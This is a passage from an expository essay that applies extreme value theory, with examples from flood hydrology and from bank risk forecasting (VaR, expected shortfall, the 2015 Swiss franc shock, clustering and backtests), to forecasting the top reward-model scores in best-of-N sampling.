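The natural remedy is to fit each type separately and combine the results. Miniussi, Villarini and Marani, in *Analyses Through the Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution Identify Contributions of Tropical Cyclones*, separated cyclone rainfall from other rainfall at six US locations, and their approach outperformed models that treated all rain alike. But splitting a short record leaves even less data for the rare type, which is the one that matters. Karlovits and Arabi report that US federal flood guidelines left mixed populations to future research in both 1982 and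 2019. The question is still open, and *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study* (2025) compares five methods for rivers with several kinds of flood.

Best-of-N shares this fault more directly than any other in this section. A rare type of response can supply the winner at large N even if no bug gives it enormous scores. Suppose one painkiller response in 5,000 is a long table of doses, and the scores of these tables are Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A sample of 300 will probably contain none. But a batch of 100,000 contains about 20, and the best of them scores 4.9 on average, compared with 4.4 for the best ordinary response. A developer can sort responses by type more easily than a hydrologist can sort old floods, but only for types that have already appeared.

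### Does a fitted tail add knowledge?

Klemeš (2000) argued in *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* that 50 years of increasingly mathematical methods had not made estimates of rare floods more valid, and that the fitted distributions were probably less valid than the curves engineers had once extended by eye. The second part of the paper criticises "theoretically based" methods and the myths that Klemeš believed they had created about upper tails.

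The limit theorems leave out the physics. They justify a GEV or GPD only when the small floods in the record and the large one in the forecast come from the same distribution, and they cannot show whether that is true. On the Ahr, an excellent fit to 74 years of floods did not show how large a flood summer storms could cause.

One response is to pool records from many sites. Reed (2002), in *Discussion of "Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions, I and II"*, cites Hosking and Wallis's work on pooling, and the rain gauge data offer some support for it. About 20% of individual gauges had a negative ξ, but when Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis averaged the gauges within each cell of a world map, only 52 of 534 cells had a negative average. But pooling cannot reveal a kind of flood that is missing from every record. Using historical floods is a better response to Klemeš, because they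 are direct evidence about the range in question, even when their size is uncertain.

Physical limits are another possible source of knowledge, but experts disagree about them. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that well over a metre of rain in one day at San Juan was physically unrealistic, but Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis consider any upper limit on daily rainfall physically inconsistent.

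Sisson and colleagues tried adding an upper limit m to the GEV by dividing its distribution function by the function's value at m. The tail can then stay heavy almost up to the limit, whereas a negative ξ makes it thin out much earlier. They recommend this only when the limit is known for certain. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) concludes more broadly from the Venezuelan data that better risk estimates will need atmospheric physics as well as statistics.

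Klemeš's objection applies fully to reward models, because extreme value theory doesn't explain why a neural network gives one response an unusually high score. However, a hydrologist has to wait for the next flood, while a developer can generate more high-scoring responses, read them and test what raises the score.

### A changing climate

All the forecasts above assume that past and future events come from the same distribution. Vorogushyn and colleagues warn that this may not hold for the Ahr, because rivers go through flood-rich and flood-poor periods and climate change is already affecting how floods form in Europe. Old floods add information about the tail, but the older they are, the less certain it is that they still apply.

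One solution is to let the distribution change over time. Belzile and Davison analyzed the highest sea levels in Venice from 1887 to 2019 with a model whose location parameter increases linearly while σ and ξ stay fixed. They used it to estimate each year's chance of a flood above the 194 cm reached in 1966. They found that such a flood would remain unlikely for at least two decades despite the rising sea, even without flood barriers.

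In a model like this, the 100-year flood no longer has a single value, because each year has its own chance of a flood above a given level. The analyst combines these chances across years, as Jones and colleagues combine them across queries. The forecast now depends on the future trend as well as the tail, and a linear trend fitted to past data may not continue.

Best-of-N avoids this problem as long as the model, prompt, sampling settings and reward model stay the same. If any of them changes, the developer needs a new sample of 300. Forecasts that average over prompts can also become out of date as what users ask gradually changes, though this doesn't affect a forecast for one fixed prompt.

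## Why have forecasts of financial losses failed?

Banks forecast large losses every trading day, so they can check their forecasts far more often than hydrologists can. Their usual forecast is *value at risk* (VaR). A portfolio's one-day VaR at the 99% level is the loss that it exceeds on 1% of days, which is the return level for N = 100 days. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. If losses above a threshold t follow a GPD, and V is the VaR,

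expected shortfall = V + [σ + ξ(V − t)]/(1 − ξ).

When ξ = 0, this equals V + σ, slightly more than the V + 0.577σ that the formula for the expected top score gives at the same level.

The international bank rules known as the Basel framework first relied on VaR. The 1996 rules required enough capital to cover a bank's ten-day trading losses 99% of the time, according to *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (McNeil and Frey, 1999). But VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall is now the main measure of tail risk for banks that use their own models, according to *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026).

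### Adding extreme value theory to a volatility model

Before extreme value theory, banks mostly used two methods. *Historical simulation* is the plug-in estimator applied to past losses, so it can't forecast a loss larger than any on record. Volatility models adjusted to calm and turbulent markets, but they usually assumed Gaussian shocks and underestimated large losses. In the 1990s Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky advocated threshold fits instead. McNeil and Frey write that such methods are appealing because they have a sound theoretical basis and provide a formula that allows some extrapolation beyond the data.

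Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair were more cautious. *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory* (1998) called the optimism "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated", and described several pitfalls and ways to avoid some of them.

McNeil and Frey combined a volatility model with a threshold fit. Their volatility model is a GARCH model, in which the variance h on day t depends on the previous day's variance and the previous day's squared surprise e²:

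hₜ = a + b·e²ₜ₋₁ + c·hₜ₋₁.

A large surprise therefore raises the forecast variance for the days that follow. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the GARCH model to the last 1,000 days, and forecast tomorrow's average return and standard deviation.
2. Divide each past surprise by the standard deviation the model gives for that day. The results, called residuals, should be roughly independent.
3. Fit a GPD to the 100 largest residual losses, and calculate their VaR and expected shortfall.
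4. Multiply both by tomorrow's standard deviation and adjust for the average return.

For a period of the S&P 500 that included the crash of October 1987, the fit gave ξ = 0.22. The 99% VaR of the residuals was 2.9, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian, and the expected shortfall was 4.2, compared with 2.7. Tomorrow's VaR is therefore about 2.9% if tomorrow's standard deviation is 1%, and about 8.8% if it is 3%.

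McNeil and Frey then ran a *backtest*, which applies a method to past data as if each day were the present. They counted violations, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, for two stock indices, one share, one exchange rate and the gold price. The table gives the total number of violations over all 24,393 days.

| VaR level | Expected | McNeil and Frey's method | GARCH, Gaussian shocks | GARCH, Student-t shocks | Tail fit without volatility |
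|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,220 | 1,191 | 1,123 | 1,256 | 1,206 |
| 99% | 244 | 236 | 363 | 260 | 260 |
| 99.5% | 122 | 135 | 238 | 136 | 149 |
| Tests failed, out of 15 | | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

McNeil and Frey's combined method clearly improved on the Gaussian model, which had nearly twice the expected number of violations at the 99.5% level. But the Student-t model also passed every test, so most of the improvement came from allowing heavy tails, which doesn't require extreme value theory. Expected shortfall was harder to forecast. The Gaussian model failed every test of it, and the combined method failed four of 15.

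These forecasts also did not extrapolate beyond the data. In a window of 1,000 days, about five losses exceed the 99.5% VaR. With the developer's 300 scores, the equivalent forecast is for N = 60, where the exact finite-sample estimator already works.

### Losses come in clusters

Forecasts from the tail fit without a volatility model often failed several days in a row during market stress. Large losses cluster, so they provide less information than the same number of independent losses would.

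The *extremal index*, θ, measures this clustering. If a single loss is below a high level x with probability F(x), then N losses in a row are all below x with probability about F(x)^(θN). θ is 1 when losses are independent and smaller when they cluster, and 1/θ is the average number of extreme losses in a cluster.

Suppose each day's loss is the larger of two independent shocks, today's and yesterday's. Every large shock then causes large losses on two consecutive days. For N losses to stay below x, N + 1 shocks must stay below x. If the losses were independent, each would have its own two shocks, so 2N shocks would have to stay below x. The ratio of N + 1 to 2N approaches 1/2 as N grows, so the extremal index θ is 1/2. If losses exceed some level on 1% of days, the chance of a 250-day year without any such loss is 8% when losses are independent and 28% when they come in these pairs. The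 average is 2.5 such losses a year in both cases, so the years that do have such losses have more of them on average when losses cluster.

Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) point out that the usual threshold fit treats excesses as independent even when they aren't. The estimates still converge to the true values, but their standard errors, as usually calculated, are too small. If 100 excesses come in pairs, they carry roughly as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error of an estimated ξ near 0.2 rises from 0.12 to about 0.17.

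How much this matters depends on the forecast horizon. *Value at risk and extreme returns* recommends ignoring current volatility for long-term investors such as pension funds, because volatility clustering almost disappears in monthly returns while heavy tails remain.

Best-of-N avoids this problem because each response is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the developer's 30 excesses are 30 independent observations. The excesses would cluster if many of the 300 responses shared the same opening, as responses do in a search over partial answers.

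### The Swiss franc in January 2015

From 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and daily movements in the exchange rate became tiny. On 15 January 2015 the bank announced that it would stop, and the franc rose 16% in a day.

*What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (Danielsson, 2015) compares what standard models implied before the jump. The next table uses figures from the article's companion page, which has the same title and year, to show the one-day 99% VaR for a €1,000 portfolio. The jump was worth about €155 on that portfolio.

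| Model | VaR for 15 January | VaR for 19 January | Implied frequency of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.0 | €14.9 | not available |
| Moving average, Gaussian | €11.4 | €16.2 | once in about 10^217 years |
| GARCH, Gaussian | €1.7 | €123 | too rare to calculate |
| GARCH, Student-t | €2.1 | €218 | once in 13.9 million years |
| Extreme value theory | €13.9 | €15.9 | once in 109 years |

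The article gives 2.1 million years for the Student-t model, but both figures are absurd. Models that respond quickly to volatility did worst. They forecast low risk because the market was calm, then enormous risk after the jump, when the gap between the official rate and the market rate had already closed.

Extreme value theory gave the only reasonable estimate, but that estimate was very sensitive to the choice of data. It rose from 109 years to 2,790 when Danielsson ended the data in 2012. A window of 500 days instead of 1,000 gave 4,880 years, probably in part because the shorter window left out the turbulence of 2011.

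No tail fit could have forecast the central bank's decision, but there was other evidence that it was coming. Danielsson notes that keeping the exchange rate at 1.20 had become increasingly costly, so an end to the policy was fairly likely. *Risk* magazine's *SNB's Danthine* reports that some traders and executives described the jump as up to 300 standard deviations, while the bank's vice-chairman said it had been "absolutely certain" that the policy would end.

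In best-of-N, the source of the samples doesn't change, but strong selection can have a similar effect. Among the developer's 30 highest-scoring responses, 27 give the right dose. The best of 100,000 would score above 2.9, where the reward model's errors may matter more than the dose. If they do, the responses scoring up to 2.9 no longer show what selection will produce. As with the franc, the best evidence may come from studying the mechanism. The developer could write long, confident answers with the wrong dose and check whether the reward model scores any of them above 2.9.

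### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Commentators took this to mean events that happen once in 100,000 years.

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such a loss would be if losses were Gaussian. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution has a power-law tail with ξ = 0.25, which is close to McNeil and Frey's estimate for the S&P 500 residuals. Both columns assume 250 trading days a year.

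| Loss in standard deviations | Gaussian: once in | Student-t: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 741 days | 151 days |
| 5 | 13,932 years | 3.8 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years | 14 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10^20 years | 55 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 2,100 years |

Dowd and colleagues argue in a footnote that heavier tails would make no practical difference, because the probability of a loss of 25 standard deviations could be 10^100 times larger and still be negligible. But a power law would increase the probability by more than that. Such a loss would then be rare but not practically impossible, and clustering could explain several in a row.

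The standard deviation may also have been wrong. *WARNING* (2010) examines a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days that month. The loss was a seven-standard-deviation event when measured by the strategy's 2006 volatility, and Gaussian returns would produce one that large once in 6.4 billion years. If volatility had doubled since 2006, the same loss would have been a 3.5-standard-deviation event, expected about once in 35 years.

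*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to a similar claim about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Two partners called its losses a "10 sigma" event. Even if someone had thought the Gaussian a million times more likely than the Student-t distribution in the table, one loss of ten standard deviations would move the odds to about ten trillion to one against the Gaussian.

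Fitting a Gaussian tail to reward scores carries the same risk. A single score of ten standard deviations would refute the Gaussian assumption, but not seeing one in 300 responses is only weak evidence for it. Even if the scores followed the Student-t distribution, only about 2% of samples of 300 would contain such a score.

### When the average loss is infinite

*Operational risk* covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, mistakes and failed systems. Banks' data on these losses have such heavy tails that some fits give a ξ above 1. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined how such values affect risk estimates.

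Expected shortfall is very sensitive to ξ when ξ is near 1, because its formula divides by 1 − ξ. In a fit to the largest tenth of losses, with losses measured above the threshold in units of σ, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the 99.9% VaR from 18 to 69 and the expected shortfall at the same level from 38 to 700. At ξ = 1, the VaR is 99 and the expected shortfall is infinite.

Distributions with an infinite mean are easy to construct. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of 1/U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Every sample of 1/U has a finite average, but that average tends to grow without limit as the sample gets larger.

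A single loss can also dominate the total. For a pure power law with ξ = 2, the sum of all losses is on average about twice the largest loss, no matter how many losses there are. Nešlehová and colleagues call a version of this the "one loss causes ruin problem".

Diversification normally reduces risk, but it can increase risk when losses have very heavy tails. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/√x, so that ξ = 2. Its 99% VaR is 10,000. The sum of two such independent losses exceeds x with probability about 2/√x, so its VaR is about 40,000, twice the total of the two separate VaRs. By the same arithmetic, averaging two reward models whose independent errors have equally heavy tails would make extreme errors larger.

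Best-of-N would have this problem if the score were unbounded and its tail heavy enough, since the expected top score is finite only if ξ is below 1. Thirty excesses may not be enough to rule out a ξ of 1 or more, because an estimate of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.33. In that case, the developer could forecast the median top score instead. Published reward scores have shown much thinner tails, and the expected true reward is finite regardless when true reward is 0 or 1. The problem is more plausible for harm measured on an open-ended scale, such as money lost.

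### What backtests can detect

Recent backtests mostly test forecasts of moderate losses. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) compares 28 models on eight stock indices, but only for losses that occur on 1%, 2.5% or 5% of days. Each forecast uses 1,250 days of data, so even the rarest of these losses occurs about 12 times in that data.

A forecasting method can also perform well on average but fail in a crisis. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, tested intervals meant to contain 95% of daily returns. Their method, which adjusts intervals using recent forecast errors, covered 95.2% of S&P 500 returns from 2019 to 2025, but only 80% from February to April 2020. A Student-t GARCH model covered 94.5% in those months. For gold, however, their method covered 87% and GARCH 71%.

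Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the effective sample size for comparing tail forecasts is the number of exceedances (days when the loss exceeds the forecast), not the total number of days. The usual scoring rules give a small penalty each day for a cautious forecast and a large penalty for an exceedance. On a day without an exceedance, the less cautious forecast therefore scores better, even if it badly underestimates the risk. A 250-day window contains only about six exceedances of an accurate 97.5% VaR.

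Coelho compared six models, none based on extreme value theory, on seven stock indices from 2000 to 2026. At the 97.5% level, 73% of the statistically significant results in 250-day windows favoured the less cautious model. These results contradicted the ranking on all the other days 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for results that favoured the more cautious model.

Coelho also proves that, without an assumption about the tail, no test can show that the less cautious of two expected shortfall forecasts is better. A tiny probability of an enormous loss would reverse the ranking, and the sample would almost never include such a loss. Gui and colleagues' rare components limit forecasts of true reward in the same way.

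Detecting a bad forecast also takes a lot of data. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated a test that accumulates evidence each time a loss exceeds the forecast VaR. In one case, the forecaster had the right scale but assumed ξ = 0 when the true tail had ξ = 0.2. At the 99.9% level, the test needed about 4,100 observations, or more than 16 years of trading days, for an 80% chance of detecting the error with a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%.

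A developer can collect data much faster, but still needs enough exceedances to test a forecast. In Coelho's Gaussian simulations, distinguishing a slightly wrong interval from the correct one typically took between 126 and 237 outcomes outside the narrower interval. If comparing two return levels took about 200 exceedances, it would require 200,000 responses at N = 1,000 and 20 million at N = 100,000. Hsu and colleagues' pool of about ten million responses would provide about 10,000 exceedances at N = 1,000 but only about 100 at N = 100,000.
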